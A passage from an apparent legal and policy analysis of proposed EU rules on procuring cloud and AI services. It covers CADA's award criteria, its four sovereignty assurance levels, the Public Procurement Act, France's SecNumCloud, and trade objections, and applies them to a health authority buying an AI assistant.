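- how far the bidder strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, for example by using software or hardware designed or made in the EU
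- whether it has integrated technology developed in the EU, including models
- whether the innovation needed for the service improves security of supply and the European ecosystem
- whether the service runs, as far as the market allows, on computing, storage and networking hardware designed or made in the EU.

The second item matters most for the choice of model. The sovereignty grades would apply only to the cloud service, but Article 32 would award points for the model itself if it was developed in the EU. The criterion does not depend on the bidder's nationality, so a US company that developed its product in Munich could score well, while a Spanish software company that resells a US model could score badly. Eubelius notes that the duty would apply to contracts of any value, whereas the directive applies only above its thresholds.

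The criterion must be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract". The Commission suggests in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, that authorities could give it at most 15 of 120 points. Suppose the health authority follows this suggestion and divides the other 105 points between quality and price. In the table below, the maximum of 15 and the total of 120 come from the Commission, and the other weights and all the scores are invented.

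| | Maximum | Non-EU bid | EU bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 65 | 60 | 54 |
| Price | 40 | 34 | 32 |
| *Subtotal* | *105* | *94* | *86* |
| Union added value | 15 | 3 | 14 |
| **Total** | **120** | **97** | **100** |

The non-EU bid is better and scores higher on price, and it leads by 8 points before the authority adds the European criterion. The EU bid gains 11 points on that criterion and wins by 3. If the criterion had been worth at most 10 points, with the same proportions, the non-EU bid would have won by 96 to 95.3.

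The criterion decided this award in the ordinary sense of the word. Removing it reverses the result, so the losing bidder could argue before a review court that the authority had broken Article 32. Eubelius argues more generally that even a small weighting can decide an award, because an authority can never predict how far apart the bids will be on price and quality.

The authority would answer that "not decisive" must describe the design of the scoring, not its outcome. If the criterion could never change the winner, scoring it would be pointless, and the Commission would hardly have made it compulsory. On this reading, it is enough that the technical and financial criteria carry 105 of the 120 points. This seems the better reading, and the Commission's recital supports it by asking for a weighting that remains "proportionate and subordinate". But the article's wording favours the losing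 bidder and will not reassure buyers who already avoid such criteria for fear of litigation. Parliament and the Council could settle the matter by replacing the words "not decisive" in the article with a maximum weight. Alternatively, they could apply the criterion only to bids within, say, 5 points of each other on everything else, in which case the non-EU bid would have won.

Giving points for hardware made in the EU is harder to justify under trade law. The GPA forbids parties to "take account of" offsets, which it defines as conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content, and a preference for EU-made hardware looks very much like one. The public-order exception is a poor defence because Article 32 would apply to an assistant that drafts newsletters as well as to one that supports the police. The article allows points for some hardware from third countries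 if it strengthens security of supply and the European ecosystem, which reduces the discrimination but does not remove it.

### The 25% objective for innovative small firms

Under Article 33, each member state would have to aim, across the whole country, to award at least 25% of its procurement of cloud services and AI systems to innovative small and medium-sized enterprises, which under the EU's usual definition have fewer than 250 staff. The corresponding recital covers only procedures for buying innovation. The article does not specify whether the 25% refers to the value or the number of contracts, although member states would have to report both. If it refers to number, a country could reach the target with many small contracts while the hyperscalers kept most of the money.

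No single tender would have to meet the 25% target for small firms, so it gives the health authority no reason to reject a bid. It also does not ensure that the model is European. A ten-person company that builds an assistant on a closed US model could count towards the target, while Mistral AI, which employs several hundred people, would be too large. The target could still help small firms enter the market if authorities split contracts into lots, as Article 33 encourages.

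### The Public Procurement Act

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the 2014 directive and two related ones. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on it, and it would not apply until two years after it enters into force. The proposal contains no blanket "buy European" rule (Kroet and Pandiello, 2026, *EU's procurement overhaul sets framework for 'European preference'*). It sets common rules for preferences and leaves other laws or individual buyers to apply them.

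The rules build on *Kolin* and *Qingdao* and separate suppliers, goods and services that the EU's international agreements cover from those they don't. According to Loyens & Loeff, buyers could admit only EU and covered suppliers, require a minimum share of EU or covered content, or give such bids an advantage in price or points. The Commission could make these preferences compulsory where the EU's strategic interests require it. It could also withdraw a country's coverage, for example if that country denied EU companies market access it had promised.

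The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* promises an online tool to help buyers determine the origin of suppliers and products. The tool will have to handle cases where the origin is not obvious, such as an assistant that a Dutch company built by downloading free Chinese model weights and training them further in Finland.

The Act and CADA would treat the same US bid differently. Under the Act, a US supplier covered by the GPA would normally be treated like a European one, and a scoring advantage would help both against a Chinese rival. Under Article 32 of CADA, the US supplier could lose points to the European one. In a draft of the Act, the European Commission warned that diverging rules on European preference in different laws would be especially harmful to legal certainty. Yet the Act's general rules would not apply wherever a sector-specific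 law such as CADA provided otherwise.

The proposed Act would normally require quality criteria to carry at least 30% of the score, and the proposed CADA would count Union added value as part of quality. In a tender with 120 points, quality would therefore carry at least 36. If a buyer set quality at that minimum and gave 15 of the points to Union added value, only 21 would be left for how well the assistant summarises files, protects data and serves its users. A health authority using both laws would be wise to set the quality share well above 30%.

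The Act would also oblige buyers to consider security risks throughout a purchase, including overreliance on suppliers based in third countries, and would let them exclude bidders or end contracts if those risks materialise. For a buyer worried about continuity, these rules may be more useful than a scoring advantage, because they would still apply if a supplier's situation changed during the contract.

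### Free software and the limits of buying European

The Act explicitly recognises free software, which gives everyone the rights to use, study, share and improve it, as a way to pursue innovation. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that campaigns for such software, considers this far too narrow. In its publication *Public Procurement Act* (2026), it objects that the Commission ignores what free software contributes to resilience, and so does too little about vendor lock-in, where dependence on one supplier makes switching slow or costly. It argues that choosing a European supplier "alone does not guarantee control", and asks Parliament and the Council to make control over software the measure of technological sovereignty and to apply the four rights to all software purchases, including those of established products.

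The objection is persuasive for the software around a model. If the health authority holds the source code of its assistant and the right to change it, another company can take over maintenance when the first one fails or raises its prices. The four rights fit the model itself less well, because the right to study means little when nobody can read weights like source code. Requiring them in every purchase would also exclude all closed models, including European ones, whatever their quality. An authority could avoid that by awarding points for the right to modify the software and change suppliers. This criterion is clearly linked to the subject matter of the contract, so an authority could probably use it today.

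### Objections from trading partners

The Act quickly drew criticism from China. Tao and Ma (2026), in *EU's procurement act reportedly targets China*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quote Jian Junbo of Fudan University, who called the Act protectionist and contrary to the basic principles of the WTO. The Act names no country, but Euronews' *European Commission proposes an EU preference in public contracts* (2026) describes it as clearly aimed at Chinese companies. Jian's WTO argument is weak because the WTO's general rules on equal treatment exempt government purchasing. That is why a separate procurement agreement exists, and China has not joined it.

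The US government has stronger legal arguments and more means of pressure. Even before CADA, in its annual reports on foreign trade barriers, the Office of the US Trade Representative criticised plans for EU cloud certification that would have favoured providers under European control. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips. A criterion that rewards European hardware is hard to reconcile with that intention. In December 2025 the Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued to disadvantage American ones, and named Mistral AI and SAP among the European firms that had free access to the US market.

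The US government could act on such threats without first proving that CADA breaches the GPA, because US trade law lets it impose tariffs and other restrictions based on its own finding of unfair treatment. The WTO's appeals body has not functioned since December 2019, so a formal complaint could stall. The US measures would fall on European companies that sell in the United States, including the model developer that Article 32 would most obviously help, and would not directly affect the health authority.

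## The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and its four sovereignty levels

The four "Union assurance levels" in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would grade cloud services by sovereignty, and public bodies would have to buy at the level that matches the risk of what they do. A payroll system could stay with a US hyperscaler in an EU data centre, while a police database might have to move to a provider that no foreign state or company controls. The levels could therefore exclude some bidders, whereas the scoring rules in Article 32 would exclude no one but could tip a close contest towards a European bid.

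### Why the Commission wants grades

The European Commission's proposal starts from the public sector's dependence on a few non-EU cloud companies. Its recitals group the resulting risks into three categories. Misuse covers remote manipulation and sabotage. Access to information covers espionage and leaks of data or technology. Dependency vulnerabilities cover political or economic coercion, for example through an embargo, sanctions, or prices that a locked-in customer has to accept.

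The Commission argues that existing EU law does not deal with these risks. Cybersecurity certificates show that a service is technically secure, but it can still be subject to a foreign court. The Data Act makes it easier to switch cloud providers but does not help create European alternatives. Some member states have written their own rules for sovereign services, such as France's SecNumCloud label, so a provider selling in several countries may have to satisfy each set separately.

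The Commission proposes that requirements rise with risk. It expects that most public services will not need the highest levels, and it wants to reserve them for cases where a leak or an interruption would threaten public order. It presents this as proportionate and compatible with keeping most of the market open to foreign companies. The approach also has a practical reason. European providers have about 15% of the market, so allowing only European-controlled clouds to serve the public sector would leave many authorities without a supplier.

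### What each level would require

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria. They are cumulative, so a level 3 service must also meet all the criteria for levels 1 and 2. The bottom row gives the Commission's estimate of the share of public-sector cloud uses that would fall under each level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
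| Location | Provider, infrastructure and customer data in the EU; some support may come from outside | Subcontractors, staff and all support in the EU as well | As level 2 | As level 2, and the buyer cannot waive the rule for sensitive data |
| Staff | No rule on nationality | Screened staff or EU citizens if the buyer asks for them | EU citizens, with security clearance for classified information | As level 3 |
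| Third-country control | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Barred, unless the Commission has recognised the country | Barred |
| Software | No specific rule | List of all components; source-code audits of security-relevant foreign ones; a migration plan | As level 2 | No foreign state or company may control how a component develops |
| Training AI on data from the service | No rule | None by foreign-operated AI systems | As level 2 | As level 2 |
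| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | EU certificate, "substantial" | EU certificate, "substantial" | EU certificate, "high" |
| Proof | Self-assessment | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |
| Estimated share of uses | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

**Level 1** consists mainly of rules on location, which apply "unless the public sector body explicitly requires otherwise". This exception could weaken the level considerably, because a provider could write an instruction to export usage data into its standard contract and have every customer sign it. The one condition on foreign law requires a provider under foreign control to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before they are known to have been exploited. China has had such a reporting rule since 2021, so Chinese-controlled clouds would probably fail even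 Level 1.

The step to level 2 is larger. A provider under third-country control can still qualify, but it must show that its parent company cannot restrict the service, that no foreign state or company can access customer data or interrupt the service, and that nobody can force it to apply foreign sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law. According to the suggested audit evidence, the provider should be legally, technically and operationally unable to comply with a foreign request for data, even encrypted data. Whether a US-controlled company can ever prove this is disputed, and the dispute concerns both US law and encryption. If auditors take the wording literally, level 2 could be nearly as closed to US companies as level 3.

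Level 3 depends on who owns the company. Auditors would trace every shareholder with at least 5% of the capital or votes up to the ultimate owner. They would also check for veto rights, loans and long-term supply agreements that give someone comparable influence over the company. A European start-up financed by American investors could therefore have to explain how much influence those investors have.

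Level 4 also requires control over the software itself. At level 3, a European company could run its cloud on licensed American software if it had the source code audited and kept a plan for replacing the software. Level 4 would rule this out if the American company decided how the software was developed.

A provider claiming level 1 assesses itself, publishes a statement of conformity and takes responsibility for it. The national authority in the provider's home member state also checks the evidence, unless the provider is a small or medium-sized company. For the other levels, the provider pays an independent auditor and submits to a yearly review. The auditor must not have audited the provider under these rules in the previous ten years. The national authority then has 60 days to prepare a decision, and the other member states have another 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission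 decides. A recognised service is valid across the EU and is listed in a public register.

### Which foreign countries could qualify for level 3

Under Article 18 the Commission could recognise "associated third countries", whose companies could then apply for level 3 with the same safeguards as at level 2. (The annex refers to Article 19 here, apparently by mistake.) The country would have to meet six conditions:

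- an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately
- no powers over cloud providers that conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data
- no powers to make a provider degrade or interrupt its service, or apply sanctions that are not legitimate in the EU
- no measures that hold back state-of-the-art technology
- a market open to EU cloud providers
- equivalent access to its public procurement.

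The United States would struggle with several of these. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, an article by the Irish law firm William Fry on Mondaq, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, conceded that US firms would find the top levels very difficult to reach while that law remains in force. US export controls are another obstacle because they can make a provider withhold its best technology.

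It is less clear which countries would pass. While drafting the proposal, the Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which are natural candidates. But nearly every developed country has sanctions or export-control laws that could force a cloud company to stop serving a customer. The third condition would therefore exclude almost every country if applied strictly. If it were applied loosely, the Commission would have to make a more political than legal judgement about which countries it trusts not to use such laws against the EU.

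### What the health authority would have to do

The member state would choose the health authority's level. Under Article 29, each member state would carry out a risk assessment within a year of the Act's entry into force, and then every two years. It would first identify the public activities that use the cloud and contribute to "the preservation of public order". These could be in security, defence, justice and law enforcement, or in the sectors covered by the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which include health, energy, transport and water. It would then assign level 2, 3 or 4 to each activity, considering how sensitive the data is and how foreign access or an interruption would affect public order. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a level it considered inappropriate.

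Eubelius gives health as an example of a sector where an authority may need a higher level, but this does not determine which level is right for an assistant that summarises files and drafts letters. The Commission's example is a water company, whose billing, payroll and helpdesk would need only level 1, while its water monitoring and early-warning systems might need more. By analogy, a region's ambulance dispatch would be a strong candidate for a higher level and its letter-writing would not. The case files are a reason for choosing a higher level, because a foreign service holding the psychiatric records of a whole region, including its judges and politicians, could use them for blackmail. Two member states could reasonably choose different levels for the same assistant.

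Article 30 makes the result binding. Bodies whose activities have no bearing on public order must use services recognised at level 1, while those whose activities do affect it "shall only procure" services recognised at level 2, 3 or 4. Read literally, the second rule applies to the whole authority rather than to individual activities, so a health authority with one sensitive system would have to buy all its other services at level 2 or above, including newsletter hosting. The Commission is very unlikely to intend this, since its estimates are based on the number of uses, not authorities, but the article needs additional wording to rule it out.

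There are three exceptions, which an authority may use exceptionally and with a proper justification:

- no recognised service can supply what the authority needs and no reasonable alternative exists, provided that the authority has not caused this by drawing its tender too narrowly
- the authority ran a similar procedure in the previous year and received no suitable bids
- complying would mean buying at disproportionate cost.

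For AI, much would depend on how courts interpret the condition about narrow tenders. Suppose the health authority needs a level 3 service, and only European and open-weight models are available at that level. If it requires a benchmark score that only the best American model reaches, it has arguably narrowed the tender artificially. If it can show from its own anonymised files that the available models leave out allergies and the American one does not, it has a real reason to use the exception. An authority that had tested the candidates would have a much stronger case than one that only preferred the market leader.

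Under the exceptions, an authority that cannot find a level 3 service may buy one with no recognised level, even if a level 2 service is available. Article 30 does not require the authority to notify anyone or to look again after a set time.

If the risk assessment requires an authority to replace a cloud service it already has under contract, the member state must complete the move within 12 months. The exceptions are written for new purchases, so an authority might be allowed to buy the same service again after being required to leave it. For an AI assistant, moving the hosting can also mean changing the model, because each closed model is available only on certain clouds. The clinicians would then have to repeat their tests on the new model.

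The duty to buy recognised services would begin one year after the Act enters into force, on the same day as the deadline for member states to appoint the authorities that recognise them. Recognition can then take four months or more, so only small and medium-sized providers would be ready at once, since their level 1 statements would count automatically. Everyone else would probably rely on the first exception.

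### How much the estimates can bear

Two of the Commission's estimates that matter to the debate about whether the Act goes too far or not far enough are uncertain. The Commission based the shares in the table on discussions with three public authorities that together represent about 200 contracting authorities, and on a comparison with national schemes in France, Poland and Italy. The 20% for level 2 comes from the proportion of French public uses for which France designed SecNumCloud, although the French criteria are different. The shares are percentages of uses, not of spending. In its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026), the board that checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments approved the draft but asked for a better discussion of how representative the percentages are.

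Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports an estimated cost of about €1.6 million a year for a medium-sized body such as a national agency and €3.5 million for a ministry. The Commission called the cost of migrating existing systems "more difficult to estimate", but an authority that relies heavily on one provider's products would expect migration to be its largest expense. The Commission also estimates savings of €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years, a large part of them from joint purchasing. Public bodies could get the savings from joint purchasing without any sovereignty levels, so those savings are a weak argument for the levels.

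### Does a hosted model count as a cloud service?

CADA takes its definition of a cloud service from NIS2. Deloitte's *Responding to the new EU Tech Sovereignty Package* quotes the definition, which covers any digital service that customers can manage on demand and access remotely, and that draws on a shared pool of computing power that can grow or shrink as needed.

A hosted language model fits every part of this definition. The health authority's staff reach it over a network. The provider handles requests from many customers on the same servers and adds servers when demand rises. The authority's administrators can open accounts, choose a region or raise their usage limits without waiting for the provider's staff. Although the authority only sends text and gets text back, it is still using a computing resource, because the recitals of NIS2 include software and applications in that term.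 Webmail users have no more contact with the servers than chatbot users do. Deloitte also reports that CADA's recitals include on-demand access to AI systems.

Deloitte reads the levels narrowly, as covering access to an AI system but not the model, while the law firm Pinsent Masons describes them as applying broadly to the procurement of "cloud and AI services". Deloitte's reading fits the text better. It also matches the Commission's reasoning in preparing the proposal that AI systems are products, not services, and that the AI Act already regulates them.

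The levels would therefore control who runs the servers, who can read the prompts and who can interrupt the service, but not who trained the model, what data it was trained on, or how well it works for patients who write in a second language. An authority could buy an American or Chinese model at level 3 if a qualifying European company hosted it.

### Is the model a "software component"?

That conclusion may not hold from level 2 upwards, where a provider must have the source code of security-relevant software components from foreign manufacturers audited. If a closed American model counts as such a component, its developer would have to give a European auditor access to the source code, or the host could not offer the model.

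CADA's annexes take their definitions from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code. A hosted model has two parts. The first is an ordinary program that loads the weights, runs the prompt through them and returns the answer, usually with filters and logging around it. This program is clearly software, and it is security-relevant because it handles patients' data. The second part is the weights, which are numbers and have no source code to audit. The nearest equivalent would be the training code and data, but an auditor would learn little from them about how the model behaves.

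On the other side, the weights determine what the system does far more than the program around them. If an assistant can open files and send letters by itself, a hidden instruction in a patient's email might cause it to send the wrong file to the wrong person, which is a security weakness in the model. The suggested audit evidence also includes a description of the model's version and training sources, and records that the "build, test and release locations are in the EU". Taken literally, the location requirement would exclude any model built in California. But the list is only indicative, and these items belong to the rule against training foreign AI systems on customer data.

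On the present text the better reading is that the surrounding program needs an audit and the weights do not. Parliament and the Council would do well to say so, because the consequences are considerable:

- **If weights are software**, level 4 would exclude every closed American model, since its developer controls how it evolves. Level 4 might exclude Chinese open-weight models too, although a European host could keep its copy and develop it independently.
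- If they are not, a cloud company could pass the audit without any plan for losing its model. At levels 2 and 3 the provider must have a documented migration plan in case a vendor fails or a foreign country imposes restrictions. That is exactly what a buyer of an AI service would want for the model, and the rule would cover only the code around it.

It is also unclear whether a model developer counts as a subcontractor. At level 2, a subcontractor is any third party that has a direct contract with the cloud provider and contributes to delivering the service. A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company and keeps updating it might well qualify, and the infrastructure, assets and staff it uses for the service would then have to be in the EU. OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft on route B could fall under this. At levels 3 and 4 the definition covers only companies that may need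 access to classified or sensitive information, so a developer that never sees the prompts would fall outside it. The stricter levels would thus have the narrower definition, but the cumulative rule would make the level 2 definition apply there too. The drafters probably did not plan this with AI models in mind.

### The four routes under CADA

| Route | A cloud service under CADA? | Level it might reach | What would decide it |
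|---|---|---|---|
| A: developer's own service | Yes | Level 1, after changes | Whether account details, metadata and usage statistics stay in the EU |
| B: hyperscaler in the EU | Yes | Level 1; level 2 with strong separation from the US parent | Whether the safeguards against US orders satisfy an auditor |
| C: European model and cloud | Yes | Level 3; level 4 for some | Who owns the host, and whose software it runs |
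| D: own servers | No | None needed | The authority buys no cloud service |

On route A, OpenAI's European storage option covers customers' content, but some metadata may leave the region, which would not meet level 1 unless the authority had explicitly requested the transfer. Route B is more likely to meet level 1, because the Commission believes that US hyperscalers generally have services that would pass. The authority would still need to avoid "Global" deployments, under which prompts can go anywhere.

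The Commission had partnerships between hyperscalers and European companies in mind for level 2. William Fry's lawyers consider them a realistic way for a US provider to reach level 3, and give the example of S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales that works with Google. The level a partnership reaches may depend on how much influence the American partner keeps. An AI buyer also needs the American company to be willing to place its model's weights with the partnership.

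The Commission designed the upper levels for Route C, but having a European supplier would not be enough to meet them. A French model on a German cloud that resells American infrastructure would fail level 3 if the American company were a subcontractor with access to sensitive information.

Route D falls outside the sovereignty levels because Article 30 covers the purchase of cloud services, and an authority that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers buys no such service. The risk assessment would not cover it either, since member states only assess activities that use the cloud. This makes some sense, because foreign access and sudden withdrawal are much smaller risks when the authority hosts the model itself. But an authority with a public-order function could run a poorly documented model from anywhere in the world on its own servers without any check under CADA. If it rented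 the servers from a cloud company, the levels would apply to the rental.

Some authorities that want route D have no suitable hardware. CADA's proposed "EuroCloud Federation" would let public bodies share data centres and cloud services that they own, charging no more than the extra cost of sharing. A small health authority might run its model on a national research centre's machines without a tender. The federation would be voluntary and would depend on some public bodies having spare AI chips.

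The parts of CADA that mention AI systems directly, namely the award criteria, the target for small firms and joint purchasing by the Commission under Article 37, set no sovereignty levels for them. The Commission could start a joint purchase before any authority had asked for one, and would recover its costs through fees. The participating states could insist on a European or an open-weight model, but the Act would not require them to. It is also unclear whether an authority that meets its procurement obligations by ordering through the Commission also meets its duty to buy at the right assurance level. The Act should clarify this.

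### Too much exclusion or too little

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) that the Act excludes trusted providers because of their headquarters and organisational structure, and calls this "protectionist". The objection is accurate for levels 3 and 4, where a US-controlled provider could fail even with perfect security. By the Commission's figures, those levels cover a tenth of public uses. The objection is much less convincing for the other nine-tenths, although a strict reading of the level 2 safeguards would strengthen it.

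By contrast, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso of the European think tank Open Future and the legal scholar Kristina Irion, concludes that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open and interoperable European alternative. The figures support this conclusion. Levels 3 and 4 would reserve about 10% of public uses for European or recognised providers, and public bodies are only one part of the cloud market. The levels alone could not raise the European share of that market from 15% to the 30% that the Commission wants by 2035.

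Their most important criticism concerns the public-order threshold. They argue that the Commission describes dependence as a sovereignty problem but treats it as an information security problem, asking how much harm a leak or outage would do in each activity. About 70% of public activity would never get beyond level 1. Each payroll system or letter-drafting assistant may be low-risk by itself, but if they all depend on the same three companies, a single decision abroad could stop most of the administration. The threshold also serves patients poorly, because a leak of psychiatric files severely harms the people in them whether or not it disturbs public order.

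Warso and Irion would remove the threshold, or at least define it broadly. The Commission relies on the public-order exception in the Agreement on Government Procurement to justify excluding American bidders, and it would lose that defence if removing the threshold extended the higher levels to activities with no connection to public order. A broad definition is the safer request, and it would best answer their objection if it took account of how many small dependencies add up.

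They also warn that the levels could limit how much sovereignty an authority may demand. Article 30 requires bodies outside the public-order group to use a service "recognised under Article 17 as having a Union assurance level 1", without the words "at least". The explanatory memorandum and a recital do describe level 1 as a minimum, and a level 3 service would satisfy the requirement in any case. But an authority that its government has put in the lowest group would risk a legal challenge if it demanded level 3 for its case files. Excluded bidders would argue that the legislator had already decided what was proportionate. Today the authority could make similar demands and justify them by the sensitivity of the files. Adding the words "at least", and a sentence allowing authorities to go higher with reasons, would remove the problem.

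From level 2 upwards, the proposed Act forbids AI systems operated by foreign states or companies from training on data "generated by using the audited service". It does not expressly cover all the data that customers enter, or European providers that train their own models on customer data. The suggested audit evidence goes further and includes contract clauses that limit processing to delivering the service, but auditors need not require it. Level 1 has no restriction on training. Warso and Irion would forbid training on any customer data without the public body's explicit permission. This would change little for the large providers, given their existing defaults, and there seems to be no good reason against it.

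The arguments for and against including hardware are more evenly balanced. Warso and Irion want the assessment to include critical hardware, because software and chips depend on each other. The Commission leaves hardware to other laws, such as the revised Cybersecurity Act, which covers equipment suppliers. If level 4 required European chips, no AI service could reach it today, which would push every buyer into using the exceptions. A duty to list the hardware and its origin would be a more useful start.

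Their last main objection is to the Commission's own role. It would write the method for the risk assessments, overrule member states that set the wrong level, settle disputes over the recognition of services, decide which foreign countries qualify, and amend the criteria, which it would have to review at least every 18 months. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and recognition under Article 18 could easily become a concession in those negotiations. A committee of member states votes on recognition and on the risk method, and Parliament or the Council can block changes to the criteria within two months, but committee votes rarely attract public attention. Warso and Irion propose an independent board of national authorities to coordinate, and want the Commission to consult the public before it recognises a country and to publish its reasoning on each condition. The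 duty to publish seems the strongest of these ideas, because national authorities can also come under pressure from Washington.

### Where the negotiations stand

*The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), published on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, predicts that the sovereignty levels will be a central dispute between the Council and Parliament. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls CADA the part of the Commission's package that matters most for transatlantic relations, and quotes a senior Commission official who celebrated its launch as "Tech Liberation Day!" As of early November 2026, neither the Council nor Parliament had settled its position.

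The Commission, Parliament and the Council have agreed to aim to finish negotiations by the end of 2027, and the Commission expects the Act to take effect in early 2029. Moves to new providers could then last into 2030. A health authority that signs a three-year contract now would probably not have to migrate before the contract ends, but a longer contract should include a right to leave without penalty if the member state assigns a sovereignty level that the supplier cannot meet.

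## The case for suppliers under European control

Levels 3 and 4 of the proposed Act would exclude most providers under foreign control. The argument for excluding them is older than the Act. Its main advocates are CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, EuroStack, an industry initiative, and the French government. It has four steps:

1. A supplier ultimately obeys the state that can punish it.
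2. Neither contracts nor technical measures can reliably override that state's law.
3. Critical public services therefore need suppliers that no third country controls.
4. Public demand would allow such suppliers to grow.

### Why a promise or an encryption key may not be enough

EuroStack's *A Proposed Framework for a “Buy European” Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025) argues that a supplier with a non-European parent company is "legally incapable of resisting disclosure orders from its home government", whatever its contract promises. That is too strong, since companies can contest such orders in court and sometimes win. But a foreign court decides the outcome, under a law that European voters cannot change.

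Vincent Strubel, the head of France's national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, made this more careful case under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). He also explained why encryption does not solve the problem. A customer can encrypt stored files, but a cloud that processes them needs the key next to the data, so the provider can read them. Confidential computing, which isolates data inside the processor during use, is meant to close this gap, but Strubel considers it neither reliable enough nor widely applicable. The health authority's assistant, for example, cannot summarise a case file without processing its readable text. Encryption also does not help if a foreign government orders the provider to stop the service.

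Strubel assesses foreign states by the leverage they hold, whatever their intentions, and declines to sort them into allies and adversaries. His reason is that some technology choices bind a country for 20 or 30 years, and today's alliances may not last that long.

### Whether public demand can build the suppliers

Heads of French cloud companies testified to the same inquiry on 21 April (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2026). Octave Klaba of OVHcloud estimated that European governments and the Commission spend about €10 billion a year with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He said European providers mostly get public contracts worth €100,000 to €1 million a year. With revenue of €1.2 billion, OVHcloud can invest only about €350 million a year.

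Damien Lucas of Scaleway, another French provider, estimated that the European public cloud market is worth at least €80 billion a year and that about €50 billion of it would have to move to European companies. Each euro of growth takes three euros of investment, so this would cost €150 billion. If both estimates are right, moving every public contract would achieve only a fifth of the shift Lucas wants. Both men run companies that would gain from such a shift.

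In *EC's Tech Sovereignty Package* (June 2026), EuroStack accepts that steering part of public demand to European suppliers would probably not make a massive difference in volume. It values such purchases mainly as a signal to private investors, who it thinks will decide the outcome. The fourth step is therefore the weakest, but the other three do not depend on it. A police force could need a supplier beyond foreign control even if its contract did nothing for European industry.

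### Three ways of writing the rule

EuroStack proposes five tests for bidders. The first, ownership, is pass or fail. A bidder's ultimate parent must have its seat in the EU or a closely associated country such as Norway or Switzerland, and no one from outside these countries may have decisive control. Buyers would then score bidders on open technology, operations in Europe, data protection and the share of research done in Europe. EuroStack describes the ownership test as a selection criterion, but the 2014 directive does not allow selection by ownership, so the test would need the new regulation that EuroStack also requests.

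CISPE's proposal is more flexible. In March 2026 it organised a letter to the Commission from the heads of 25 providers, summarised in its *Put Cloud Sovereignty, Resilience, and Fair Competition at the Heart of CADA* (2026). They asked for reserved shares of public contracts or, failing that, a rule of "Buy European – Ensure Resilience – or Explain". Where European control is not feasible, they would accept safeguards such as customer-held encryption keys, though in Strubel's view such keys do not protect data during processing.

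France already has a working test, the SecNumCloud qualification for cloud services. Its current version, set out in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), contains a chapter on protection against non-EU law:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state.
- No company based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, and all such companies together may not hold more than 39%.
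- These shareholders may not have a veto or appoint a majority of the board.
- A non-EU company that supplies part of the service must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, including logs and administrators' identities.
- The provider must be able to keep the service running with its own skills or with services available from at least two other companies, unless the supplier is itself qualified.

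SecNumCloud's 39% ceiling is just below the 40% of votes at which French company law can presume control. The ceiling makes SecNumCloud stricter than level 3 of CADA in one respect. If many American funds together held 45% of a provider, none of them with special influence, the provider would fail SecNumCloud but might pass at level 3.

The same chapter requires the service to respect the EU's values, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, and lets assessors consider the provider's links with a foreign government. Few purchasing rules connect European values and digital sovereignty so directly.

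According to Strubel, France's operators of vital importance, such as the largest energy and transport companies, must use SecNumCloud for any critical system they place in the cloud. A 2024 law also requires protected hosting for sensitive government data. A buyer still has to read the contract, because a SecNumCloud provider may also sell services that are not qualified. If the provider loses its qualification, the buyer must be able to leave without penalty.

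### The dispute over the European certificate

France wanted a similar test in the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), which the EU's cybersecurity agency began drafting after the Commission requested it in 2019. Drafts from 2022 and 2023 included protection against non-EU law at the highest grade. Several member states, including the Netherlands, opposed this, as did the US government and the large American providers. The draft of March 2024 dropped the ownership rules and required providers only to disclose where they keep data and which laws apply to it.

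Supporters of the French position argue that a top-level security certificate misleads buyers if a foreign authority can still access the data. Opponents answer that a security certificate should measure how well a provider protects its systems, and that ownership is a political matter. Both points are reasonable, so CADA's levels test cybersecurity and foreign control separately.

The disagreement is also about how to assess providers. In a question to the French government, a member of the Assemblée nationale complained that the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency had supported Amazon's "sovereign" cloud in direct opposition to SecNumCloud. Strubel called the differences with Germany slight. German officials prefer graded scales to a single demanding qualification, as does the Commission in its purchasing framework. He finds scales useful for measuring dependence but not for protection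 against foreign law, because a provider is either exposed to that law or not. A service could score well overall and still be fully exposed.

Strubel would combine a pass-or-fail certificate with a score. He expects the Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which deals with non-technical risks, to reopen the debate that the EUCS left unsettled.

### "Sovereignty washing"

EuroStack uses this phrase for labelling non-European services as European. It covers two quite different arrangements.

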